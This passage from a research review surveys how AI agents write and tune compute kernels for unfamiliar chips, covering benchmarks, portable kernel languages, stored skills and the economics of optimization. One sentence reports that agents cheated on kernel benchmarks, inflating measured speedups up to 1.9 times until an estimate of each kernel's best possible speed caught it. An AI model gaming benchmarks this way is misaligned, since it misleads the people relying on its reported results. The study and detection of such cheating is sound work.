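The average score fell by 58% when the streaming instructions became available, even though the chip and the expert kernels were the same in all three rows and every option the agent had in the first row was still available in the others. The agent mostly replaced Neon code with streaming code that it couldn't write well, or returned to plain C++ after repeated errors. With all of SME2 available, it tried the matrix tiles in only two versions, and neither passed the tests.

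Part of this loss probably comes from the setup. The instructions required the agents to use the target extension rather than fall back to an older one, which would have discouraged Luna from returning to Neon. A company could time the old and new kernels and keep the faster one. Its users would then see no slowdown, but the matrix unit they had paid for would stay idle.

The problem was milder on Amazon's Graviton4, where Luna scored 1.11 with Neon alone, 0.95 when it could also use SVE, and 1.10 with SVE2. SVE vectors on that chip are no longer than Neon's, so switching to them had little benefit. About half the drop with SVE came from runs where the agent never produced a correct SVE kernel and fell back to plain code.

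### How the expert's code affects the score

A high score in KernelShift often reflects the expert reference more than the agent. Across the 79 kernels tested on SVE, agents tended to score lower where the expert code had a larger speed advantage over plain code (rank correlation −0.69, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders). In llama.cpp, the expert kernel for one normalization step is only 1.3 times as fast as plain code, and agents typically wrote versions six times as fast as the expert's. For one type of four-bit matrix multiplication, the expert kernels are 25 to 29 times as fast as plain code, and agents reached only 0.57 to 0.69 of expert speed.

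Huang and colleagues also estimated how close each kernel came to the hardware's limit. The expert code in ncnn and llama.cpp reached 7 to 8% of that limit, while the best agents' code reached 16 to 19%. In KleidiAI, the expert code reached 43%, compared with 30% for the best agent's code.

Early software for new chips is usually weak, so agents may be useful well before they match experts, provided they can write working code for the chip at all. AMD's chip ran DeepSeek V4 Pro with slow general-purpose code in its first days. A kernel at half of expert speed would have been a large improvement, even though it would score only 0.5 on KernelShift.

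KernelShift covers only CPUs, and each kernel runs on a single core, so it leaves out the coordination that takes up much of the effort on accelerators. Newer hardware also has fewer expert kernels to compare against. All the SME2 evidence comes from 20 kernels in one library, and the cross-generation comparison uses six of them. The budget of 40 calls is also small compared with the seven days Nvidia's AVO agent spent optimizing attention. When Huang and colleagues raised the limit to 100 calls, Sonnet 4.6 gained another 23 to 25% on a set of SVE kernels, but they did not publish the same test for SME2.

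### Accelerators with little public code

In mid-2025, language models could write very few working kernels for anything but Nvidia GPUs. *MultiKernelBench* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 285 tasks for three kinds of chip, with one attempt per task and a simple addition kernel as an example. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 47% of the tasks in Nvidia's CUDA, 8.4% in Pallas (Google's Python-based kernel language) and 2.1% in AscendC (the language for Huawei's AI chips). DeepSeek-R1 was the best model on CUDA, at 52.6%, but among the worst on Pallas, at 2.8%.

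Many of the failures came from invented functions. For a softmax task on the Huawei chip, one model called a ready-made softmax function that doesn't exist. About three quarters of the failed AscendC compilations produced this kind of error. Pallas code nearly always passed the compilation check, but only because Python reports such mistakes when the program runs.

Wen and colleagues attribute these differences to the amount of code for each platform in the models' training data. They didn't measure that amount, since the training data are mostly secret. The languages also differ in difficulty. But the large share of invented names suggests a lack of training data more than a general weakness at programming.

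Having the solution on the public internet may not help much either. Of KernelShift's 20 SME2 kernels, six have expert versions that appeared only after GPT-5.6 Luna's training data ended. Luna scored 0.088 on those six and 0.082 on the 14 older ones, so it showed no visible advantage on the kernels that may have been in its training data. A few expert files are probably not enough for a model to learn a new style of programming, although a test with so few kernels could miss a small effect.

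#### Google's TPUs

In *JAXBench*, a newer test of Pallas, Tschand, Hong and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash write kernels for 50 operations on Google's TPU v6e. The model could write up to 144 versions for each operation and received feedback from the chip. They compared the kernels with the output of XLA, Google's compiler.

| Method | Operations with a correct kernel | Average speed relative to XLA |
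|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 13 of 50 | 1.01 |
| Revision using errors and timings | 32 of 50 | 1.18 |
| Revision plus TPU documentation | 48 of 50 | 1.28 |
| Autocomp (documentation and a structured search) | 45 of 50 | 1.36 |

The averages count every failure as 1, because a user without a working kernel can keep the compiler's version. KernelShift's scores would look much better under that rule.

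Even with feedback, about 94% of the versions in the revision loop failed to compile or crashed on the first run when the model had no documentation, mostly because it misused Pallas functions. The chip requires, for example, block dimensions divisible by 8 and 128. According to Tschand and colleagues, the error messages don't include these constraints, so the model couldn't learn them from its failures.

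Google's library also has expert kernels for eight of the operations, and these averaged 2.08 times the speed of XLA, compared with 1.60 for Autocomp. Autocomp beat the experts on two of the eight, but it produced no correct kernel for two kinds of attention that read data scattered through memory. A good kernel would have helped most there, since the expert kernel for one of them was 6.9 times as fast as XLA.

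#### Amazon's Trainium

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AccelOpt*, had more success on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, without giving the agent any expert advice on optimization. They tested 14 kernels and compared each one's speed with a roofline estimate of the fastest it could run. On average, AccelOpt raised the kernels from 49% to 61% of that limit on the first Trainium and from 45% to 59% on the second.

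In each round, the system takes its six best kernels so far. One language model writes 12 plans for improving each kernel, and another makes two attempts at every plan. This produces 144 new kernels per round and about 2,300 over 16 rounds. The model that writes the plans also summarizes the most instructive successes and failures for the next round. These summaries cut the cost by 16 to 17% but did little to improve the final kernels.

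AccelOpt started from working Trainium code, most of it generated by Amazon's compiler. The models therefore had correct examples of the language, which Gemini lacked when translating ordinary JAX code into Pallas. Many of the improvements also needed little knowledge of the chip. For example, one baseline kernel rearranged the same block of data 16 times, and the agent's version did it once.

Zhang and colleagues also ran AccelOpt on 24 Triton kernels for the H100, a much more familiar chip. It made them 1.27 times as fast on average, compared with about 1.23 times on the first Trainium. The tasks and baselines differ, so this is weak evidence that unfamiliar hardware matters less once an agent has working code to revise.

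Zhang and colleagues could compare AccelOpt's results with human work on two Trainium kernels. For Mamba, an alternative to attention, Amazon's tutorial has three successively faster versions, the best of which reaches 52.7% of the limit. AccelOpt started from the slowest and reached 54.6%, though the tutorial versions may not be the best that experts could write. For a kernel that encodes token positions, AccelOpt raised a human-written example from 21.1% to 29.6%, which is 1.4 times as fast but still far from the limit.

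AccelOpt stalled on some kernels that were already above 80% of the limit and had little left to gain. It also stalled on a kernel whose matrices were too small to fill Trainium's matrix unit, where three successive rounds produced no correct new versions.

With open models, the search cost about $223 for all 14 kernels on the first Trainium, or $16 each. Asking Claude Sonnet 4 repeatedly for improved versions gave almost the same speedup for about $5,800. At $16 a kernel, a chipmaker could afford to run such a search on thousands of kernels at launch, if its compiler can produce working versions to start from.

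### What documentation and examples can fix

Tschand and colleagues gave Gemini a summary of the TPU, a reference for the relevant Pallas functions, selected code examples and a list of rules. With this documentation, the share of correct versions rose from 5.8% to 37.3%. The average speed rose much less, from 1.18 to 1.28 times that of XLA.

Wen and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they replaced the addition example with one from the same category as the task. Three models that had solved none of the matrix multiplications for Huawei's chip then solved 24 to 35% of them. On the TPU, the rate rose from zero to between 35 and 41%. The relevant examples helped the models write working kernels, but none of these kernels was faster than PyTorch's own.

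Arm's documentation helped GPT-5.6 Luna even less in Huang and colleagues' trials. Its score fell from 1.07 to 1.00 on SVE and rose from 0.083 to 0.130 on SME2. The SME2 score rose because Luna used the older Neon instructions more often. It wrote 14 of its 20 final kernels in Neon, up from 7, and none of the best versions used streaming vectors. Luna had scored 0.141 when it could use only Neon, so the documentation mostly brought its score back to a level it could already reach.

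A list of common SME2 mistakes, with examples of failed code, worked better. It doubled the score from 0.083 to 0.167, although 5 of the 20 kernels became slower. The new score is still only slightly above the Neon-only score and about a sixth of expert speed. Such a list also can't be complete when a chip is first released, because someone has to make the mistakes first.

The models failed in different ways, which probably explains much of the difference between the TPU and Arm results. Gemini was inventing Pallas functions, and a list of the real ones corrects that directly. Luna's compile errors on SME2 also fell from 102 to 54 with the documentation, but it still had to design a kernel around matrix tiles. The two trials also used different models and documents. Luna was among the weaker models on SVE, so a stronger model might have made better use of Arm's manual.

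#### Advice from expert kernels

The best models now have little trouble writing correct code for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. *D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 26 tasks on the B200, a Blackwell GPU, with up to 350 turns each. The models produced correct kernels in 93.1% of cases without help, and in 98.5% when given written advice based on expert kernels but not the experts' code.

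The advice had a larger effect on speed, making the kernels from GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol 1.47 times as fast on average. For each task, it covered the algorithm, data movement and low-level techniques. One task repeatedly updates a 4,096 by 11,008 matrix, and the advice explained how to do most of that work on 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. That idea comes from algebra, so a better B200 manual wouldn't contain it.

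*KLINEAGE* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to extract such knowledge automatically. The system removes the optimizations from an expert-written kernel one at a time, checking after each step that the simpler version still works. It then reverses the steps and records each one as a "skill", with the conditions under which it applies. A skill for wide memory reads, for instance, would note how the data must be aligned in memory.

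An agent with these skills produced correct kernels for five operations on each of two Nvidia chips, an H100 and a workstation card from the Blackwell generation. The kernels averaged 1.12 times the speed of the vendors' kernels, but the skills came from expert kernels for the same operations. On five other operations on the H100, the agent's kernels were 1.73 times as fast as those from an agent given the expert source code instead of the skills. In the same comparison on Huawei's chip, they were 1.41 times as fast. Building a set of skills for one of the Nvidia chips cost about $100.

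The method needs expert kernels to take apart, and Zhang and colleagues built a separate set of skills for each chip. On a new chip, it could therefore help only after experts had written the first few kernels. The advice in D2K-Bench has the same limit. The method could still shorten the lag by spreading the experts' techniques to hundreds of other operations.

#### A smaller language and a speed limit

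Another approach reduces how much the model needs to have learned in training. Hari and colleagues designed µCUTLASS, a small language in which a model specifies only the main choices, such as tile shape, number format and the operations to fuse. A compiler checks these choices and generates the long, intricate CUTLASS code. Most kernels take 10 to 20 lines of µCUTLASS. The grammar is about 170 lines long, so it fits in the prompt, and the model can learn the language there without examples in its training data.

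When GPT-5 mini wrote low-level code for 59 KernelBench problems on an H100, its kernels ran at 0.40 times PyTorch's speed. With µCUTLASS and the same number of attempts, it reached 1.27 times. Hari and colleagues then added a "speed-of-light" estimate, a roofline calculation of the best possible time, which the agent used to choose what to try next. That raised the result to 1.56 times, ahead of the larger GPT-5 writing low-level code. GPT-5 with both aids reached 2.07 times, level with the newer GPT-5.2 without them.

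Hari and colleagues also used the estimate to decide when to stop optimizing a kernel. Moving effort away from kernels that were near their limit or no longer improving saved 19 to 43% of the model's tokens while keeping at least 95% of the speedup. They used the estimate to catch cheating too, which would otherwise have made the reported speedups up to 1.9 times too high.

The speed-of-light estimate would be easier to transfer to a new chip than µCUTLASS. The estimate needs only the chip's specifications, which the maker can supply at launch. For µCUTLASS, someone must first extend the compiler, and the underlying CUTLASS code must already support the chip. µCUTLASS's coverage already varied across Nvidia's generations. For example, it handled grouped convolutions, an operation in vision models, on Ampere but not on Hopper. Hari and colleagues showed that a weak model can use a small language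 well, but they tested µCUTLASS on the H100, so their results don't show that the language would be ready in time for a new chip.

### Whether stronger models are closing the gap

Stronger models do better on unfamiliar hardware in most of these tests. Tschand and colleagues repeated their experiment on five operations with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is more capable and more expensive than Flash.

| Method, five TPU operations | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
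|---|---|---|
| Revision without documentation | 1.07 | 2.43 |
| Revision with documentation | 1.59 | 3.82 |
| Autocomp | 2.35 | 3.79 |

Tschand and colleagues conclude that documentation matters more than model size, and they have good evidence for this on correctness. For speed on these five operations, however, the better model helped more. Switching from Flash to Pro raised the average speed relative to XLA from 1.07 to 2.43, while giving Flash the documentation raised it to 1.59. The best results needed both Pro and the documentation. Without documentation, only 17% of Pro's versions were correct, and it never produced a working kernel for one of the five operations.

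The Huawei results have also improved since 2025. In Wen and colleagues' AscendC test, the three best-performing models solved none of the 100 tasks that combine several operations. Zhang and colleagues gave the same category of tasks to a newer model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with up to 30 minutes per task. Its kernels averaged 0.63 times PyTorch's speed without the extracted skills and 2.09 times with them. The newer model could test and revise its code, while the older ones had a single attempt, so the change of model accounts for only part of the improvement.

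In KernelShift, Opus 4.8 was the only one of five models to use SME2's tiles regularly, which suggests that the ability is recent and still uncommon. However, the comparison left out some of the strongest models available, which might have done better on SME2. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested only on SVE, and Claude Fable 5.1 only in a separate trial on Graviton4, where its kernels made llama.cpp process prompts 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast.

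Scores on a particular chip may also rise because the chip becomes more familiar. Li and colleagues tested the B200 well over a year after its first large shipments, by which time FlashAttention-4 and many other Blackwell kernels were public. Newer models may have learned from that code, or they may be better at working out unfamiliar hardware, which is the only one of the two that would help in a chip's first months. The test can't separate these explanations.

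Testing at a chip's launch, using models trained before its software was public, could separate them. None of these benchmarks covers Rubin, which would be a fairly mild test because it can run Blackwell kernels. Feynman, which may require a full rewrite, would be closer to the step from SVE to SME2.

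## What carries over from one hardware generation to the next

A project to speed up a kernel can also produce a better algorithm, a set of tests and a record of what worked. How long each stays useful depends mostly on how specific it is to the chip.

| Result of the work | How long it lasts | What ends its use |
|---|---|---|
| Tile sizes, register splits and similar settings | Often one chip | A different amount of memory or number of SMs |
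| Code built on special instructions | One chip or one family | A chip without those instructions |
| Source code in a portable language | Several chips, often below the best speed | A chip the compiler doesn't support |
| Algorithms | Since 2022, in FlashAttention's case | A better algorithm or a new model design |
| Correctness tests | As long as models use the operation | A new model design |
| Stored advice and trained skill | Unclear | Advice that no longer suits the chip or the model |

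Kernels lose a lot of performance when their settings and instructions no longer fit the hardware. *Evaluating CUDA Tile for AI Workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs* (Yadav, Zhao and Kumar) cites losses of 20 to 50% for hand-tuned kernels that move to another architecture without retuning. *KERNELBLASTER* (Dong, Modi and colleagues, 2026) gives a drop of about 47% for FlashAttention-2 when it moved to the H100. This is presumably a drop in the share of peak performance achieved, since the H100 is much faster than its predecessor.

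### Algorithms

All four versions of FlashAttention compute attention in tiles with a running softmax, which never needs a whole row of scores at once. It keeps the largest score so far, *m*, and the total so far, *t*, and corrects both after each tile:

new *m* = the larger of the old *m* and the tile's largest score

new *t* = e^(old *m* − new *m*) × old *t* + the sum of e^(score − new *m*) over the tile

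Powers of two make a simpler example than powers of *e*. Suppose a row contains the scores 3, 1, 5 and 4, and each tile holds two of them. After the first tile, *m* is 3 and *t* is 2⁰ + 2⁻² = 1.25. The second tile raises *m* to 5. The kernel multiplies the old total by 2³⁻⁵ = 0.25, which gives 0.3125, and adds 2⁰ + 2⁻¹ = 1.5. The result, 1.8125, is the same as the total computed from the whole row at once. The kernel corrects its running weighted average of the values by the same factor.

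Working in tiles and keeping a running total only requires a chip to have a small, fast memory and a large, slow one, as all recent accelerators do. FlashAttention-4 and the kernel by Stashuk and colleagues both still use this method, though they handle the maximum differently.

Yadav and colleagues' measurements show that much of an old kernel's value comes from its algorithm. They timed causal attention on an H100 NVL, a B200 and an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card from the Blackwell generation. At 4,096 tokens, FlashAttention-2 was 16 times as fast as an ordinary version that writes all the scores to main memory. This was true on both the H100 and the B200, even though FlashAttention-2 doesn't use the B200's special instructions. At 8,192 tokens, the table of scores had 17 billion entries, and the ordinary version ran out of memory on all three chips.

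On the B200, however, FlashAttention-2 ran at only 40% of the speed of a newer kernel in the same test. Its users kept the large gain from the algorithm but got less than half the speed the chip could reach.

#### Better ordering

FlashAttention-4 also improved the order in which SMs process tiles. In causal attention, tiles near the end of a sequence take longer because their tokens attend to more earlier tokens. The usual order puts the short tiles first, so a few SMs are still working on long tiles at the end while the others are idle.

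Suppose two SMs must process four tiles that take 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of time. If they start with the shortest tiles, one SM processes the 1-unit and 3-unit tiles, the other processes the 2-unit and 4-unit tiles, and the job takes 6 units. If they start with the longest, one processes the 4-unit and 1-unit tiles, the other processes the 3-unit and 2-unit tiles, and both finish after 5. Scheduling theorists call the second order longest-processing-time-first.

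Zadouri and colleagues found that sorting all the tiles by length works badly, because the SMs then switch among more keys and values than the shared cache can hold. Their kernel instead finishes one sequence at a time. It divides the sequence's attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) into groups whose keys and values fit in the cache, and processes the longest tiles first within each group. The principle works on any GPU, but the best group size depends on the cache.

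On an H200, this order raised throughput by 4 to 8% for standard attention and by 7 to 14% for a variant in which several query heads share keys and values. It also improved FlashAttention-3, which is for Hopper chips. Hopper owners therefore gained from a project for the next generation, though they could have had the same improvement from the start if someone had thought of it.

A similar trick works for batches of sequences with different lengths. A small kernel sorts the sequences by how long their slowest tile will take, and the attention kernel processes them in that order. A program can save the order and reuse it, so the sorting adds no lasting overhead.

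Simplifying the mathematics also helps on every chip. In one KernelBench task, Dong and colleagues' agent made the code 20 times as fast as PyTorch, mainly by deleting two steps that didn't change the result. Each took the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, but the sum had only one term, so the output equaled the input. Deleting such steps will still help on future chips, but few real programs contain them.

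### Vendor libraries

Most users get new techniques through libraries, without editing any kernels. When Nvidia added many of FlashAttention-4's techniques to cuDNN, programs that already called cuDNN for attention could become faster with a library update. Those techniques no longer depend on one research group's code, and Nvidia has a commercial reason to adapt them to its next chip.

Libraries can also take over some of the tuning. According to NVIDIA's *What’s New and Important in CUDA Toolkit 13.0*, cuBLAS gained an experimental option that times several algorithms on the user's matrix sizes and picks the fastest. cuBLAS saves that choice only for the running program's library session. Because the search is automatic, it runs again on a new chip.

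However, calling a library doesn't guarantee that its best kernel will run. Yadav and colleagues called cuDNN's attention through PyTorch and measured only 163 TFLOP/s on a B200. In Zadouri and colleagues' benchmarks, cuDNN's speed was within a factor of 1.3 of FlashAttention-4's, which implies that it was several times higher than 163 TFLOP/s. PyTorch can choose among several implementations of attention, so it may not have used cuDNN's fast implementation in Yadav and colleagues' test.

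Libraries may also be less well tuned for less prominent chips. On the RTX PRO 6000, a Triton kernel was 22% faster than cuBLAS in one 16-bit format but about as fast in another.

New techniques eventually stop reaching old chips because new software drops support for them. CUDA 13.0 cannot compile code for chips below compute capability 7.5, which include the V100, Nvidia's main data-center GPU before the A100. Developers who want to support those chips have to stay on CUDA 12.9 or earlier. Nvidia will maintain the last compatible driver for three years.

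### Portable languages

Portable kernel languages leave many chip-specific choices to a compiler. In Triton, a programmer specifies which tiles to load, multiply and store. The compiler divides each tile among threads, places the data in shared memory and chooses the matrix instructions. CUDA Tile, which Nvidia introduced in late 2025, works in much the same way. In Yadav and colleagues' comparison, a matrix multiplication kernel took 22 lines in CUDA Tile, 53 in Triton and 123 in CUDA with WMMA, an older Nvidia interface to the tensor cores.

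CuTe-DSL, the language used to write FlashAttention-4, leaves most of these choices to the programmer. It is a Python counterpart to CUTLASS that gives the same control over the hardware, and programmers can insert PTX instructions for features CuTe-DSL lacks. Its main advantage is fast compilation. FlashAttention-4's forward kernel compiles in 2.5 seconds, while FlashAttention-3's, written in C++, takes 55. At those speeds, compiling the 576 combinations from the earlier autotuning example one at a time would take 24 minutes instead of almost nine hours.

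A CuTe-DSL kernel may still need a redesign for a new chip, but each attempt takes less time. Zadouri and colleagues say that people with only a few months of GPU programming experience can extend FlashAttention-4, and developers have already built variants that skip blocks of the score table.

An improvement to the Triton or CUDA Tile compiler can speed up every kernel written in that language. The table below, calculated from Yadav and colleagues' data, shows how much faster the same source code ran on the B200 than on the H100 NVL. It includes cuBLAS for comparison because Nvidia tunes that library for each generation.

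| Code | Speed on the B200 relative to the H100 NVL |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, cuBLAS | 2.8 to 3.4 |
| Matrix multiplication, Triton | 2.0 to 2.7 |
| Matrix multiplication, CUDA with WMMA | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Matrix multiplication, CUDA without tensor cores | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Attention, Triton | 1.4 to 2.2 |
| Attention, FlashAttention-2 | 1.3 to 1.5 |

Triton code benefited more from the move from the H100 to the B200 than hand-written CUDA did. At 4,096 tokens, the Triton attention kernel was 6% slower than FlashAttention-2 on the H100 but 31% faster on the B200. The WMMA kernel ran on both chips, but it fell from about a quarter of cuBLAS's speed on the H100 to an eighth on the B200.

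Only the source code stayed the same in these tests. The B200 had a newer version of Triton, and an autotuner tried 18 configurations of the matrix kernel. When Yadav and colleagues say that Triton needs no architecture-specific tuning, they mean that nobody had to do the tuning by hand.

#### What portability costs

Kernels in portable languages are usually slower than the best code for a given chip. The attention columns below are for 4,096 tokens, and the matrix multiplication ranges cover four sizes.

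| Chip | Triton, matrix multiplication vs cuBLAS | CUDA Tile, matrix multiplication vs cuBLAS | Triton, attention vs FlashAttention-2 | CUDA Tile, attention vs FlashAttention-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 NVL | 76–98% | Does not run | 94% | Does not run |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 92–101% | 69–79% | 86% | 53% |
| B200 | 62–70% | 52–63% | 131% | 251% |

Triton reaches 62 to 101% of cuBLAS's performance, and the lowest figures all come from the B200, the most powerful of the three chips. Compilers also lag behind new hardware, because their developers have to learn to use each new chip.

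CUDA Tile's 60-line attention kernel reached 1,007 TFLOP/s on the B200, which Yadav and colleagues call the best available. The result is less impressive than it looks because they did not test FlashAttention-4, which reaches up to 1,613 TFLOP/s on the same chip, and FlashAttention-2 is a weak baseline there.

The gap to the best code is larger for Triton. Zadouri and colleagues measured FlashAttention-4 at 2.1 to 2.7 times the speed of a Triton attention kernel on the B200. But a Triton kernel may be ready much sooner, and for an operation with no expert-written kernel, it could be the fastest code available.

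#### Nvidia's promise of forward compatibility

In the CUDA 13.0 announcement, Nvidia promised that code written for its tile model would not just run on future GPUs but run fast: "Write once, run fast—now and on GPUs to come". Nvidia argues that programs refer only to tiles, so a future compiler can map the same program onto future tensor cores.

Yadav and colleagues' results don't yet support the promise, even for existing chips. CUDA Tile didn't run on Hopper when they tested it, and the attention kernel that did so well on the B200 reached only 53% of FlashAttention-2's speed on the RTX PRO 6000, a chip from the same generation.

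They blame the second result on an immature compiler and differences between the chips, including the workstation card's smaller shared memory. They also emphasize that the kernel was 5.6 times as fast on the B200. Most of that difference probably comes from the hardware, since cuBLAS ran a large matrix multiplication 4.3 times as fast on the B200. The comparison with FlashAttention-2 is better evidence of a weakness in the compiler.

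Programmers still have to make some decisions for each chip. One CUDA Tile setting controls how many groups of threads cooperate, and its best value differed between the two Blackwell chips. A wrong value could make a kernel four times slower. CUDA Tile lets programmers list a different value for each chip, but they can't know the best value for a chip that doesn't exist yet.

These tests can't show whether the promise will hold, because it concerns future chips. A proper test would run today's CUDA Tile kernels unchanged on Rubin and compare them with kernels tuned for Rubin. The compiler's performance on the workstation card could also improve, since Yadav and colleagues tested an early version.

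### Tests and measurements

A correctness test depends on the operation and hardly at all on the chip. In KernelShift, the Arm benchmark, Huang and colleagues can set up all 99 tasks on every generation of hardware. An agent can therefore check its work on a new chip from the start, but it may have no expert kernel to match for speed, since few exist yet.

Records of real workloads also remain useful on a new chip. Huang and colleagues ran vision and language models and recorded the matrix sizes and sequence lengths the models used. Many of the benchmark's roughly 1,600 test cases come from these records, which become outdated when people change models rather than chips.

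Timings and profiles, by contrast, must be measured again on each chip, and they matter a great deal to the search. On one set of tasks, Dong and colleagues' agent reached 1.57 times PyTorch's speed with full profiler reports, but only 1.22 times when given just the number of clock cycles. A chipmaker can therefore help agents by having a good profiler ready at launch.

### Stored experience

Agents usually start each kernel with no memory of earlier ones. Dong and colleagues, most of whom work at Nvidia, built KernelBlaster to keep one. Its knowledge base is about 50 KB of text listing common performance problems, the optimizations that might fix each one, and the expected speedups.

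For each kernel, the system works as follows:

1. A profiler measures the kernel, and a language model matches the result to a known problem, such as waiting for memory, or adds a new one.
2. The system picks several of the listed optimizations at random, favoring those with the highest expected speedup.
3. The model applies them, and the system tests and times the results.
4. The model compares the actual speedups with the expected ones, explains the differences and revises the knowledge base.

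The system also learns from failures. On an L40S, another Nvidia GPU, over half of the repeated attempts to overlap more instructions gained less than 1%, while copying tiles into shared memory before using the tensor cores gave a median speedup of 2.4 times. The order of optimizations is therefore also worth recording.

An agent with the same profiler data but no memory produced kernels that were 1.67 times slower. A simpler agent, which wrote a new version directly from the code and the profile, used 2.4 times as many tokens.

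Dong and colleagues also took a knowledge base built on an A6000, from Nvidia's Ampere generation, and reused it on other GPUs. They report that this let the system apply known optimizations sooner. But they measured how quickly the agent tried optimizations and did not compare the final kernels with those produced using a knowledge base built on the new GPU. They also did not test Blackwell.

The optimizations that worked most often were general ones, such as changing how many threads share the work or how much each thread does. On the H100, the agent was not observed using the Hopper-specific technique of assigning different jobs to groups of threads, which FlashAttention-3 relies on. The knowledge base may have transferred well partly because it contained little that was specific to one chip.

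#### A skill library inside the training loop

*daVinci-kernel* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines stored experience with reinforcement learning. It trains one language model to choose relevant skills from a library, write kernels using them and turn successful attempts into new skills. Each skill has a name, a short description, keywords and a longer explanation with code.

Before the model writes a kernel, a keyword search finds 20 candidate skills and the model selects up to three. It proposes a new skill only if its best attempt is more than 1.2 times as fast as both PyTorch and its own first attempt. The system then repeats the task with the new skill in the prompt and adds the skill to the library only if the first attempt now meets that standard.

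Fu and colleagues also tested versions without some of these parts. The table shows the share of tasks on which each version produced a correct kernel that was faster than PyTorch, and the share on which it produced one at least twice as fast. The tasks combine several operations, and the two models have 8 and 14 billion parameters.

| Version | 8B, any speedup | 8B, at least twofold | 14B, any speedup | 14B, at least twofold |
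|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 44.8% | 7.9% | 70.6% | 6.2% |
| Trained with skills, tested without them | 20.6% | 3.8% | 49.8% | 3.6% |
| No skills in training or testing | 51.6% | 2.1% | 65.6% | 4.9% |
| Skills, but only kernel writing trained | 45.1% | 3.1% | 63.7% | 4.5% |

Skills helped the smaller model achieve large speedups much more often, but it beat PyTorch by any margin less often than the version that never had skills. The larger model improved slightly on both measures.

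The model also came to depend on the library. Without it, the smaller model beat PyTorch on 20.6% of tasks, compared with 51.6% when it was trained without skills from the start. A chipmaker or AI company that reuses such a model on a new chip would also need to keep the library useful.

Skills can become outdated even if the chip stays the same. Fu and colleagues argue that simple advice becomes less useful to a model as it learns, so the system must also learn to choose and write better skills. When they trained the system only to write kernels, large speedups became less common, and the larger model's results declined late in training.

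The paper's evidence for using the model to select skills is mixed. When keyword search alone selected the skills, and again only kernel writing was trained, the larger model achieved twofold speedups on 9.1% of these tasks, compared with 6.2% for the full system. On the hardest tasks, which are whole networks, the full system did better, achieving twofold speedups on 1.3%, compared with 0.8% for keyword search.

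In their main experiments, Fu and colleagues don't move the library to another generation of chips, but their check on new skills would be easy to reuse there. A team could rerun the old tasks on the new chip and drop every skill that no longer helps.

#### A notepad that did not help

Huang and colleagues tried a simpler kind of memory and did not see the large gain that Dong and colleagues saw. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna a notepad that it could use across kernels, and its average score on 32 SVE kernels fell from 1.07 to 0.97 times expert speed. The drop may be due to chance, since repeated runs of the same agent on another Arm chip typically differed by up to 0.07.

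The notepad result comes from one fairly weak model, so it doesn't show that memory is useless. Besides storing notes, KernelBlaster and daVinci-kernel look up entries that suit the current kernel and compare advice with measured speedups. That may explain the difference in results, but nobody has compared the three kinds of memory with the same model and chip.

### Whether old experience misleads

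Experience with old chips could teach a model general principles that help on a new one, or habits that no longer work. The A6000 result is weak evidence that this experience helps. The SME2 results suggest that it hurts, since most of the models kept writing the older style of vector code, which performed far worse than expert kernels that used the matrix tiles.

Much of what makes an agent's kernel fast is hardware-specific. When Huang and colleagues barred Luna from using special vector instructions directly and left that work to the compiler, its SVE score fell from 1.07 to 0.30. Knowledge of loops and memory would still apply on a new chip, but most of the speed on these kernels came from knowing the instructions.

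None of these experiments isolates the effect of training on an older generation's kernels. Researchers could do that by training two copies of a model, only one of them on kernels for the old chip, and testing both on the new one. The SME2 results can't replace such a test, because the models that wrote vector code may not have known how to use matrix tiles. In that case, the old kernels didn't mislead them, and without training on those kernels they might have done even worse.

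### Chip design

Optimization could have its most lasting effect by changing the design of later chips. Google DeepMind described one such change when it introduced AlphaEvolve in 2025. Its engineers gave AlphaEvolve the source code for an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix unit and asked for a version that used less chip area and power. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits, TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google included the change in an upcoming TPU.

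Google DeepMind also acknowledged that its chip design tools had independently found the same saving at a later stage, so the TPU would probably have had it anyway. AlphaEvolve was editing a circuit directly, so the case shows that the same search method works on hardware, but it isn't an example of chip designers responding to a problem found while optimizing a kernel.

The B300 doubled the throughput of the exponential unit, which was a bottleneck for attention on the B200. Zadouri and colleagues report the change without giving a reason for it, so it isn't clear that this is such an example. FlashAttention-4 itself can't have been the reason, because Nvidia announced the B300 in March 2025, five months before Tri Dao showed an early version of the kernel.

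## Whether faster re-tuning compounds or only shortens the lag

Faster tuning could help the owner of a fleet of accelerators in two ways. It could raise output once, which economists call a level effect. If the chips do 25% more work from now on, the owner stays 25% ahead of where it would have been. Faster tuning could instead raise the growth rate of output, which is a growth effect, and then the lead widens every year. The owner can't easily tell the two effects apart for the first year or two, because output rises faster than before in both cases.

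### What one optimization is worth

An optimization saves a share of the compute it runs on, for as long as it runs:

compute saved = share saved × compute it runs on × time until something replaces it

A company with 10,000 accelerators might spend 20% of their running time on one kernel. A new version that runs 1.25 times as fast would cut this to 16%, freeing 4% of the company's compute, the equivalent of 400 accelerators. At $250,000 for a server with eight H100s, those 400 would cost $12.5 million, or about $200,000 a month over five years. A $5,000 search that finds the new kernel would therefore pay for itself in less than a day, and each month of delay would waste about $200,000 of hardware.

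The saving ends when the company retires the chips, changes the model or finds a better kernel. Long before that, it shrinks relative to the rest of the company's compute. Suppose total compute triples every year, slightly slower than Epoch AI's recent estimate for the world. Assume nobody retires a chip and each year's purchases all belong to one generation. A stock of 1 unit then grows to 3 in the first year, and the new generation supplies 2 of them.

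| End of year | Total compute | Compute on the first year's chips | Share of the total | Saving from a 4% optimization, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 67% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 22% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 27 | 2 | 7% | 0.3% |

The optimization still saves the same amount of compute in the third year, but it matters only a ninth as much to the company.

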